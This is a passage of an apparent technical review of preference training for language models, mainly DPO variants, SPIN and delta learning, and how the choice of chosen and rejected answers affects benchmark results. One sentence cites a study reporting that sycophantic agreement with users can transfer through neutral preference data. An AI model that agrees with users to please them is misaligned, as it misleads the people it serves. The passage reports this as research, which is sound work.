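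A wider gap helped much less. When the chosen answers were identical, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8. Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points, but in those comparisons the chosen answers weren't equally good.

In this experiment, the chosen answers mattered more on other benchmarks too. Better chosen answers added 1.4 to 3.0 points on MMLU and 1.9 to 3.1 on IFEval, while a wider gap changed each score by less than a point. The stronger effect of rejected answers in the first experiment came largely from the worst tier, where the gap to the best answers was 7.6. Very bad rejected answers may therefore have an effect that moderately bad ones don't.

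### The policy's own answers compared with more SFT

Pan and colleagues tested the prediction of Theorem 4.5 by training on the best answers with either continued SFT or online DPO. Online DPO used the current policy's answers as the rejected ones.

In the most direct test so far, self-generated negatives added very little to good chosen answers. On UltraFeedback, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 37.6 with online DPO and 35.8 with SFT. On Open Assistant 2, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. The starting model scored 12.7, so SFT alone produced 93% of online DPO's gain on UltraFeedback and 95% on Open Assistant 2.

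The remaining difference might still be real. Online DPO scored higher in nine of ten comparisons across the two datasets and five benchmarks, by half a point on average, but without error bars it's hard to tell whether this is more than noise. Pan and colleagues also don't report how often the policy generated new rejected answers. If it didn't do so at every training step, the answers would have been slightly out of date, which could explain their small contribution.

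The comparison with SFT was fair in this test, unlike in the DNO study, because SFT's peak learning rate was twice DPO's. The result doesn't conflict with SPIN's finding that more SFT lowered scores, because SPIN's SFT run reused data the model had already trained on, while the answers in this test were new to the model.

Online DPO used the same best answers as the earlier runs, so readers can also compare self-generated negatives with rejected answers from the dataset. Pan and colleagues don't discuss this comparison.

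| Training on the best UltraFeedback answers | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no rejected answers | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, policy's own answers rejected | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, dataset's high-tier answers rejected | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO, dataset's worst answers rejected | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

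Self-generated negatives gave the highest AlpacaEval 2 score, but the dataset's rejected answers from every tier did better on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA. Training with the worst tier gave MMLU and IFEval scores more than 3 points higher than SFT on the same chosen answers. Rejected answers can therefore matter considerably, even though those generated by the policy itself added little.

The source, quality and freshness of the rejected answers all differ between these runs. Freshness probably explains at least part of the result, since fresh samples from the policy mostly cancel out, unlike a fixed set of answers from elsewhere. The advantage on AlpacaEval 2 didn't carry over to Open Assistant 2, where the worst tier scored 20.9 and the policy's own answers scored 19.0.

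### Mixing in some of the policy's answers

In another experiment, Pan and colleagues replaced only 10% or 20% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs that included an answer from the policy. When the best answers were used as the chosen ones, replacing 10% raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, which was higher than when the policy wrote every rejected answer. GSM8K rose from 80.8 to 82.2, but TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Replacing 20% gave almost the same results.

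With poor chosen answers, replacing 10% raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only from 25.8 to 27.7. This probably overstates the gain, because 25.8 is the score for low/worst pairs, while the average quality that Pan and colleagues report for the chosen answers matches the medium tier. Medium/worst pairs scored 26.7, which would reduce the gain to 1.0.

An increase of almost 5 points from a tenth of the pairs looks like strong evidence for self-generated negatives. But the main text and the appendix disagree about which side of the pair the policy wrote. The main text describes the policy's answers as rejected ones, and a note in the appendix adds that the chosen answers stayed the same. The algorithm in the appendix does something different:

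1. The starting model writes eight answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the best.
2. If this answer scores higher than the original chosen answer, it becomes the chosen answer, and the original chosen answer becomes the rejected one.
3. Otherwise, it becomes the rejected answer, and the original chosen answer stays in place.

If Pan and colleagues followed the algorithm, some of the gain could have come from higher-quality chosen answers. Their quality statistics don't show whether it did. They list exactly the same averages for the mixed datasets as for the unmixed ones, for both chosen and rejected answers, so the figures probably describe the data before any replacement.

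The policy's best answer would beat a poor chosen answer more often than a good one, so the algorithm should have improved the chosen side most in the dataset with poor chosen answers. The gain was smaller in that dataset, which is weak evidence in favor of the main text's description.

In either case, this doesn't test SPIN's procedure. The reward model selected the best of eight answers from the starting model, so any rejected answer from the policy was one of its stronger attempts, and these answers wouldn't cancel out.

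### How bad should the rejected answer be?

Pan and colleagues got their best results by rejecting the worst of five answers, a much less extreme choice than the worst of several hundred. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had the policy write up to 400 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with a reward model. They then chose rejected answers by how many standard deviations their scores were from the prompt's average.

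The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the highest-scoring of 400 answers always as the chosen one. Only the rejected answer changes.

| Score of the rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0 |
| Two standard deviations below average | 49.1 |
| One standard deviation below average | 48.3 |
| Average | 48.2 |
| One standard deviation above average | 42.3 |
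| Two standard deviations above average | 28.4 |

(Xiao and colleagues list a starting score of 16.6 alongside these results, but elsewhere they give 23.8 for the same model.)

The model learned little when the rejected answer was nearly as good as the chosen one, and using the very worst answer lowered the score by 7 points. But the score changed by less than a point as the rejected answer's quality varied from average to two standard deviations below average. A single random sample is roughly average, so selecting a worse one brought little benefit here.

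Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor result with the lowest-scoring answers to overfitting, because those pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. They also argue that a very large difference in reward weakens the training signal. But in that argument they put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which uses implicit rewards instead. Every pair therefore starts with the same weight, however much its answers differ in quality.

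A more likely explanation is that the worst of 400 answers often has an obvious fault, such as broken or irrelevant text. The model can then separate the pair by avoiding that fault, without learning what makes an ordinary answer better. This would also explain the low training loss. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of 400 is typically about three standard deviations below the average, while the worst of five is only about 1.2 below. Pan and colleagues' worst tier was a much less extreme selection, although it isn't directly comparable because it came from several models.

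Xiao and colleagues recommend using the worst of five random answers as the rejected example and the best of a larger number as the chosen one. As that larger number rose from 5 to 200, all four models they tested improved, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct declined slightly toward the end. Only the chosen answers changed, so the result supports Pan and colleagues' view that better chosen answers help.

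*RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a simpler comparison with a Llama-2-7B model. The model generated 16 answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best as the chosen answer. The rejected answer was either the worst of the 16 or a random pick from the other 15. The paper also tests SFT on the best answers alone. Its AlpacaEval figures are win rates against an older OpenAI model on 300 questions, without a length correction.

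| Rejected answer | AlpacaEval, helpfulness prompts | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, WebGPT prompts | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.2 | 5.12 | 60.2 | 5.12 |
| None (SFT on the best answers) | 60.2 | 4.84 | 68.2 | 5.15 |
| Random | 70.0 | 5.07 | 69.9 | 5.04 |
| Worst | 72.5 | 5.34 | 69.2 | 5.24 |

Pan and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the choice of rejected answer makes little difference. On AlpacaEval, rejecting random answers and rejecting the worst answers gave results within a standard error (about 2.6 points) of each other. On MT-Bench, however, rejecting random answers slightly lowered the model's score on both sets of prompts, while rejecting the worst answers raised it. Khaki and colleagues suggest that a random choice sometimes rejects a good answer, which makes training noisy.

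The comparison with SFT is also informative because the chosen answers are the same. On the helpfulness prompts, adding a random rejected answer raised the AlpacaEval win rate by almost 10 points. On the WebGPT prompts, it raised the win rate by less than 2 points, and the MT-Bench score fell. Khaki and colleagues used different training procedures for SFT and DPO, so the larger gain may not come entirely from the rejected answers.

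Their preferred method keeps every pair of answers whose reward gap exceeds a threshold, so it changes both sides of the pair and the number of pairs. With the same reward model, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 74.2% to 79.7% on the helpfulness prompts but lowered it from 74.9% to 67.6% on the WebGPT prompts.

In both studies, the policy wrote every answer, so they isolate the quality of the rejected answer better than Pan and colleagues do. They can't show whether equally good answers from another model would have worked as well.

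### Learning from two weaker models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) offer another account of why preference pairs work. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, they propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, the delta, even if it could already write something as good as the better one. This challenges Pan and colleagues' view that the chosen answers limit how well the model can perform.

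Geng and colleagues first tested the idea by counting the sections with bold headings in each answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 sections. SFT on answers with three sections reduced the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO with three sections in the chosen answer and two in the rejected answer raised it to 81.1, and the model began to turn almost every word into a heading. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered the average to 1.1. When both answers had three sections, the average barely changed from its initial value, ending at 6.1.

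The model therefore went far beyond the chosen answers, which Pan and colleagues' formula allows when β is small. The experiment also shows the danger of going that far, since 81 headings is not an improvement.

Geng and colleagues next used the policy's own answers in turn as the chosen and the rejected responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50,000 prompts, each with one answer from the model itself and one from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

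| Training | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers chosen and smaller model's rejected | 64.3 |
| DPO, smaller model's answers chosen and own rejected | 63.2 |

The two DPO runs used the same answers and differed only in which one was preferred. The alternatives were usually worse than the policy's own answers. Rejecting the policy's answers lowered the average, and choosing them raised it slightly. The effect depended on which answer was better, and an answer wasn't a useful negative just because the policy wrote it. The differences are about a point or less, so this is modest evidence.

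Geng and colleagues' main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, as Pan and colleagues' tests did. The model's developers had built their preference data from strong models' answers, using GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took all the chosen answers from one small model and all the rejected answers from an even smaller one in the same family. They used no judge and assumed the larger model's answer was better.

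| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets, which used answers from Qwen 2.5 3B as the chosen ones, matched the original dataset. Qwen 2.5 3B itself averaged 57.5, about the same as the starting model, so the trained model ended up well ahead of the model that wrote its chosen answers. Qwen 2.5 1.5B averaged only 45.8, yet using its answers as the chosen ones still added 2.1 points. These gains depended on the rejected answers. In a separate test, SFT on Qwen answers helped only when the Qwen model was stronger than the model being trained.

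When GPT-4o relabelled the best dataset, it agreed with the assumption about model size on 80.5% of pairs. Training on its labels gave an average score of 62.9, no better than the 63.4 from the original labels. This suggests that mislabelled pairs aren't necessarily harmful if the chosen source is clearly better on average. They are a greater risk in SPIN, because its rejected source improves during training.

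Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the models' answers on a five-point scale. Results improved as the gap in average rating grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the starting model's own, improving them further also brought little gain.

Geng and colleagues' result seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found large gains from better chosen answers with the same starting model. Benchmarks explain part of the difference. Pan and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Geng and colleagues also used the best rejected source for each chosen model when they analyzed chosen quality, whereas Pan and colleagues often worked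 with small gaps between chosen and rejected answers.

Two of the 21 pairings made the student model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues suspect that training pushed the student away from answers that were much better than its own. Self-generated rejected answers would avoid this problem, since they can't be much better than what the student already writes.

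The main experiment shows that strong results don't require self-generated negatives, but it doesn't compare self-generated negatives with the smaller model's answers. If Qwen 2.5 3B supplied the chosen answers, the student's own answers would be about as good on average, so the hypothesis implies that using them as rejected examples would achieve little. If a much stronger model supplied the chosen answers, the student's would be clearly worse and could provide a useful delta.

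### Delta learning in Olmo 3 and a later challenge

Developers soon used delta learning in a larger project. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a preference dataset called Dolci Think DPO for improving reasoning. The developers took answers that were no longer useful as training data on their own and paired them with worse ones, making the rejected answers as poor as possible to widen the gap. They report gains across a wide range of benchmarks beyond what SFT alone could provide.

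This approach is almost the opposite of rejecting what the policy currently writes. It aims for a clear difference in ability, whether or not the policy would make the same mistakes. But the recipe combines many choices about prompts, answers and training, so its success doesn't show that very poor rejected answers are best.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found much weaker results from pairs of this kind. They kept the prompts from OLMo-2-1B's preference dataset, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, but replaced the answers with those of a larger and a smaller model from one family. The original data raised OLMo-2-1B-SFT's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the replacement data lowered it by 0.1 points on average across several model pairs. They also tested data from one model pair on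 six other models with up to 8 billion parameters, which either gained less than they did from the original data or got worse.

They explain this with a simple formula. Suppose the chosen source shows some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, with probability p_c, and the rejected source shows it with probability p_r. If the two write independently, guessing the chosen answer from this feature alone succeeds with probability

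$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If one source uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, guessing a response's source from bullet points alone is right 75% of the time. More data doesn't help, because models can learn the same shortcut from the added pairs. In one dataset, formatting alone separated chosen from rejected answers to GSM8K problems almost perfectly. During training, the models also learned to distinguish chosen from rejected answers much more reliably than with the original data, but without a matching gain on benchmarks.

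SPIN pairs have the same weakness, but refreshing the rejected answers should reduce it. If the policy raises its use of bullet points from 30% to 70%, bullet points will predict the chosen answer only 55% of the time in the next round. With rejected answers from a fixed outside model, the figure would stay at 75% throughout training. This possible advantage of self-generated negatives doesn't depend on their quality, but Curci and colleagues didn't test it.

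A consistent difference between two models can also pass on unwanted behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with users can spread through preference data with neutral content. The paper includes tests of Tülu-3-8B-SFT on delta-learning data.

It isn't clear why Geng and colleagues' recipe worked so much better. It matched the original preference data on both OLMo-2-7B-SFT and Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Curci and colleagues used other pairs of models, mostly smaller students, and a version of the DPO loss that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length. They didn't test Qwen 2.5 3B against 1.5B, the pair that gave Geng and colleagues their best results.

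Their final experiment drew answers from nine models instead of two, still without a judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark scores and took each pair's answers from two different tiers, so the same model could supply chosen answers in some pairs and rejected answers in others. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct gained 1.45 points, up from an average of 0.55 when the data came from a single pair of models. The gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma-2-2B and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5-4B-Chat. Mistral-7B-Instruct gained almost nothing from either the two-model or the nine-model data, and judge-ranked answers still performed much better.

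## Tasks where answers can be checked

Most mathematics problems have one correct final answer, so a program can check whether a model's solution reaches it. Developers can then reject only the policy's wrong solutions, instead of assuming that everything the policy writes is worse than the target. But if the policy always solves a problem, there is no wrong solution to reject.

These checks are also sometimes wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls checking the final answer simple but brittle, because a model may solve a problem correctly but format the answer differently. A solution can also reach the right answer through a wrong step, and sometimes the reference answer is wrong.

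### What a checker adds

When a checker limits fresh rejected answers to wrong solutions, their effects no longer cancel out, and their contribution depends on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p, and training changes only the log-odds of a correct solution, log(p/(1 − p)). At the first step of DPO, when both answers have equal weight, raising the log-probability of a correct solution increases these log-odds with strength 1 − p, and lowering that of a wrong solution increases them with strength p.

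When the policy solves a problem 80% of the time, rejecting a wrong solution supplies 80% of the push toward correct solutions, compared with only 10% when it solves the problem 10% of the time. On a problem the policy never solves, rejecting one wrong solution makes other wrong solutions more likely, so only the chosen answer can help.

This calculation treats each solution as a single choice. Real solutions have many steps, and a wrong solution may share most of its steps with a correct one.

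### A student's mistakes and a teacher's solutions

In *Orca-Math*, Mitra, Khanpour and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B on about 200,000 math word problems with solutions by GPT-4-Turbo. Language models had generated about four fifths of the problems from existing ones. After one pass of SFT, Mistral-7B attempted each problem four times, and GPT-4 compared its final answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. Attempts with a different answer became rejected solutions. The chosen solutions were GPT-4-Turbo's and any of Mistral-7B's that reached the same answer.

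The student model answered about 80,000 problems correctly on all four attempts, so Mitra and colleagues took the rejected answers for these from other problems. The student therefore learned to prefer a correct solution to one problem over a wrong solution to a different one.

They trained with DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs of answers. The table gives accuracy on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K.

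| Training after the first pass of SFT | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 79.91 |
| One more pass of SFT | 81.50 |
| Two more passes of SFT | 80.44 |
| One round of DPO | 84.23 |
| One round of KTO | 85.06 |
| Two rounds of KTO | 86.87 |
| DPO, only the teacher's solutions chosen | 81.96 |
| KTO, only the teacher's solutions chosen | 82.79 |
| DPO, without the problems the student always solved | 60.73 |
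| KTO, without the problems the student always solved | 85.22 |

Two rounds of KTO added 7.0 points. More SFT on the same solutions added at most 1.6, and a third pass lowered the score, so KTO added at least 5.4 points more than the extra SFT did.

Much of that gain depended on the student's own correct solutions. When only the teacher's solutions served as chosen examples, as in SPIN, DPO beat a second pass of SFT by 0.5 points and KTO beat it by 1.3. The standard error of each score is about one point, so the DPO difference could easily be noise. But leaving out the student's correct solutions also meant less training, because a problem with two correct and two wrong attempts gives six pairs with them and two without.

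When Mitra and colleagues removed the problems that the student always solved, DPO's score dropped to 60.73, far below the score with no preference training, while KTO's hardly changed. This drop is harder to explain. One possible cause is that each remaining pair sets a correct solution against a wrong one to the same problem. The two can share much of their text, and DPO may then lower the probability of both. Whatever the cause, DPO's good result depended on the removed pairs, which contained none of the student's mistakes on the problem in question.

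The labels depended on the accuracy of the teacher, GPT-4-Turbo. For one existing dataset, Mitra and colleagues kept only the 6,216 of 7,943 problems on which the teacher matched the reference answer. If those were all the matches, the teacher disagreed with the reference on more than a fifth of the problems. The generated problems had no independent reference, so some of the student's correct solutions may have been labeled as rejected.

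### Finding the step that went wrong

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of using solutions written by a student model, either DeepSeek-Math-7B or Llama-2-7B. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems modeled on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, along with solutions. The table gives each result as the amount of this data that SFT would need to match it.

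| Training | Equivalent amount of data |
|---|---|
| SFT on the stronger models' solutions | 1× |
| SFT on the student's own correct solutions | 2× |
| DPO on whole correct and wrong solutions | no gain over SFT |
| DPO with wrong solutions cut off at the critical mistake | 8× |

So knowing that a solution was wrong didn't help until Setlur and colleagues also located the mistake. They did this with the advantage, a measure from reinforcement learning. Let Q be the probability that the student reaches the correct answer if it continues from a given point. The advantage of a step is the change in Q that it causes:

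$$A(\text{step } i) = Q(\text{after step } i) - Q(\text{before step } i)$$

In one GSM8K problem, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give twice as much, so she needs another $5. In a made-up example, a student has a 70% chance of success before writing the first step but gets the problem wrong.

| Step | Q afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
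| 1. Her grandparents give 2 × 15 = 30. | 80% | +10 points |
| 2. Together they give 30 + 15 = 45. | 80% | 0 |
| 3. Betty still needs 100 − 45 = 55. | 0% | −80 points |
| 4. The answer is 55. | 0% | 0 |

The third step leaves out the $50 that Betty already has. The final line is wrong too, but its advantage is zero because the solution had already failed. The method, per-step DPO, finds the first step with the lowest Q and uses the solution up to and including that step as the rejected answer. The chosen answer is a complete correct solution.

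When DPO compares whole solutions, it pushes down the probability of every step in the rejected answer, including sound steps that may also appear in the chosen answer. It also pushes up the probability of every step in the chosen answer, including steps that don't help. In one solution from Setlur and colleagues, the model claims that Betty needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars but still gets the right answer, so checking the final answer doesn't catch the faulty step.

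To test the danger, they inserted misleading steps into the student's correct solutions. SFT on these solutions produced a worse model than the student. Per-step DPO then improved accuracy by more than 6%. In another test, on MATH, they also used correct solutions cut off at a doubtful step as rejected examples, which lowered the error rate at every dataset size.

Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on ideal step-level pairs gives

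$$\pi(\text{step} \mid \text{earlier steps}) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(\text{step} \mid \text{earlier steps})\,\exp(A/\beta)$$

They used β = 0.3 for GSM8K. In the example, this would multiply the third step's weight by about 0.07 and the first step's by 1.4, before rescaling. But the proof assumes that each pair of steps continues the same partial solution and that the choice between them depends on their advantages. The practical method compares a shortened solution with a complete one, and the rejected solution still contains the sound steps. The theorem therefore supports the general idea more than the exact procedure.

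### What "eightfold" measures

The eightfold figure covers problems and solutions from the stronger models but excludes the compute needed to find the mistakes. Setlur and colleagues used eight wrong solutions per problem and estimated Q by sampling up to five continuations from the student model at each step, counting a success if any was correct. Solutions with six steps would require about 240 extra continuations per problem.

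Accuracy also improves slowly as the amount of data grows. With SFT, the error rate fell roughly in proportion to D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH, where D is the amount of data. If those trends hold, eight times as much data reduces errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. An error rate of 40% on GSM8K would fall to about 29%, and one of 60% on MATH to about 54%.

It's also unclear how far the result applies to fixed good answers. Setlur and colleagues describe pairing the stronger models' solutions with the student's mistakes, but they write in their implementation notes that the chosen and rejected answers both came from the student's data. Even without rejected answers, training on the student's own correct solutions worked as well as training on twice as much of the original data. These solutions were better training examples even with one per problem, apparently because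 the student can more easily learn from text like its own without memorizing it.

In a small planning task, rejected answers stopped helping when the model had trained too long beforehand. The model, a GPT-2, had to find a path through a graph with two branches, and the critical step was choosing the branch. Per-step DPO greatly reduced test errors when it began after 60 or 200 iterations of SFT, but did no better than SFT when it began after 580. By then the model had memorized the training graphs, so its attempts on them no longer showed that it couldn't solve new ones.

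### When the model writes both solutions

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used the policy's correct solutions as the chosen answers and its wrong ones as the rejected answers. In each iteration, Llama-2-70B-Chat wrote 20 to 30 solutions per problem, and exact matching of the final answer sorted them. They added an SFT term for the chosen solution to the DPO loss:

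$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x)$$

Here |y_w| is the length of the chosen solution in tokens, and α was 1. ARC-Challenge, in the table, consists of multiple-choice science questions.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
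| DPO with the SFT term, one iteration | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with the SFT term, final iteration | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

Adding the rejected solutions raised first-iteration accuracy over SFT on the chosen ones alone by 7.9 points on GSM8K, 5.0 on ARC-Challenge and 0.9 on MATH. But plain DPO did worse than SFT on GSM8K and MATH, so the rejected answers helped there only when the loss also included the SFT term. Running SFT and then DPO wasn't a substitute, since it gave 60.3% on GSM8K. Pang and colleagues observed that the chosen solutions became less probable during training without the term.

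For a chosen solution of 200 tokens with β = 0.1, DPO initially pushes its log-probability up with a weight of 0.05, ten times the SFT term's 0.005. DPO's weight shrinks as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, while the SFT term's stays the same. Once the gap exceeds about 2.9, the SFT term does more to raise the chosen solution's log-probability. When the chosen and rejected solutions share text, DPO's downward push on the rejected one can also cancel much of its upward push on the chosen one.

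Repeated sampling also improved accuracy. On GSM8K, a second iteration reached 78.0%, while doubling the number of pairs in the first iteration reached only 74.8%. The third and fourth iterations added 3.1 and 0.5 points. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000 as the policy improved and made fewer mistakes.

Pang and colleagues also included the dataset's human-written solution among the correct ones for each GSM8K problem. If the policy never solved a problem, the human solution was the only possible chosen answer, as in SPIN. They don't report separate results for these problems. They also say it is unclear whether the SFT term is needed when other models write the answers. SFT on the human solutions alone reached 63.5%, slightly less than SFT on the mostly self-generated chosen answers, but the set of chosen answers was much larger.

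### Training on wrong answers alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested training without chosen answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems, sampling eight solutions per problem in each batch. They trained one version only to make correct solutions more likely, and another only to make wrong solutions less likely. They also compared these with GRPO and with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that trains a second model to predict rewards.

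The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts. AIME 2025 is a harder competition. It has only 30 problems, so each problem changes its 256-attempt score by 3.3 points.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
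| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with correct solutions at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong solutions alone, as rejected examples, gave almost the full improvement in single-attempt accuracy on MATH, and the model could still solve as many problems in 256 attempts as before. Training on correct solutions also improved single-attempt accuracy but made the model's solutions less varied, so it solved fewer problems when given many attempts.

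A model can learn from wrong answers alone because lowering one token's probability raises the others'. Suppose the next token is 6 with probability 50%, 7 with 30% and 2 with 20%, and the model writes 6 in a wrong solution. The update changes the tokens' raw scores in proportion to −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10. The most likely alternative gains the most, so the method relies on the model already giving a good alternative a high probability. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method refines existing knowledge instead of teaching new behavior.

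This doesn't fully explain why the two versions differ. Zhu and colleagues define one objective as maximizing the probability of a correct solution and the other as minimizing the probability of a wrong one. These probabilities add up to 1, so the exact gradients are identical. The difference must come from how training estimates the gradients, for example by using small samples, making several updates per batch and averaging over tokens.

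Small samples probably explain much of the lost variety. If the model always solves a problem, the exact gradient is zero, but training on correct solutions still raises the probability of the eight sampled solutions at the expense of other correct ones. Over many batches, this can narrow the range of solutions the model writes. Training on wrong solutions makes no update on such a problem, because there are none to train on.

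Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics. Accuracy declined noticeably when training on wrong solutions alone continued for hundreds of steps, but keeping the correct solutions at a tenth of their usual weight avoided the decline. When they trained Qwen3-4B on wrong solutions in the mode that answers without a long chain of reasoning, that mode's accuracy on MATH rose to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% of the model's reasoning mode. This suggests that training brought out an ability the model already had.

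### Pairing checked mistakes with fixed good answers

Pairs with a fixed good answer can also use a checker's results. If the checker confirms that the policy's answer is wrong, lowering that answer's probability can make the policy's other solutions more likely, including correct ones that look nothing like the fixed answer. This should work best on problems the policy sometimes solves. On problems it never solves, the policy has to learn from the fixed answer, so the checker's results and the fixed answers could complement each other.

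The result doesn't apply to SPIN's usual procedure, which rejects both correct and wrong answers. It also provides little evidence about open-ended chat, where answers differ in degree of quality and there may be no clear set of wrong ones.

Even with a checker, DPO differs from the training that Zhu and colleagues studied. They sampled new solutions for every batch, so updates against a mistake stopped once the model no longer made it. DPO normally reuses a fixed set of pairs, so it can keep lowering the probability of a mistake that the policy has already stopped making. DPO also pushes the policy towards the particular solution given as the good answer. That might reduce variety, as training on correct solutions did, or increase it if the policy would never have produced that solution itself. Zhu and colleagues didn't test either case.

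The closest direct evidence is the *Orca-Math* run with only the teacher's solutions, where the advantage over more SFT was at most 1.3 points. The other trials with much larger gains used chosen answers written by the policy, step-level selection, or no chosen answers.

Researchers also disagree about which wrong answers to use. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) argues that models learn better from wrong answers with plausible reasoning. In the programming trials by Cai and colleagues, however, a smaller model's failed programs were more useful than the student's own, and so were failed programs to which the student assigned lower probability. Both could be right, since a plausible mistake isn't necessarily a likely one, but neither idea favors using the policy's own responses as rejected examples without selecting among them.

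## What training changes inside the model, and a safety failure

Benchmark scores don't show how training affects answers that appear in none of the training pairs. When training makes a rejected answer less probable, other answers must become more probable. Those may be good answers, bad ones, or whatever the model was already most likely to write.

### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024) found in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that lowering the probability of an already improbable answer moves probability mainly to the most probable answer. They call this the squeezing effect.

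It comes from the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. If answer i has score z_i and probability p_i, a training step of size s that pushes down answer y changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_y = -s(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = s\,p_i \ \text{ for every other answer } i$$

All the other scores rise, but the most probable answers gain the most. For example, suppose a model chooses among four answers and s is 1.

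| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

A training step that pushes down D lowers D's probability by less than one percentage point but raises A's by more than ten. Most of that gain comes from B and C, which training didn't target. After three such steps, A's probability is 95%. If B was the best answer, training the model to avoid D, which it hardly ever wrote, has made the model worse.

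To look for this in real models, Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from existing datasets, using Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the chosen and rejected answers, rephrased versions of both, answers to other prompts and random text. Almost all of these became less probable. But the total log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens, measured at each position in the chosen answer, rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The model was giving more probability to its top choices, whether or not they were good.

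The decline was steeper when the model had more SFT before DPO, because SFT had already concentrated its probabilities. SPIN also starts from an SFT model.

As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected answers were no longer improbable when DPO began. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with the usual one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. The squeezing effect was also weaker, which supports their explanation.

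### Why the policy's own answers should do less damage

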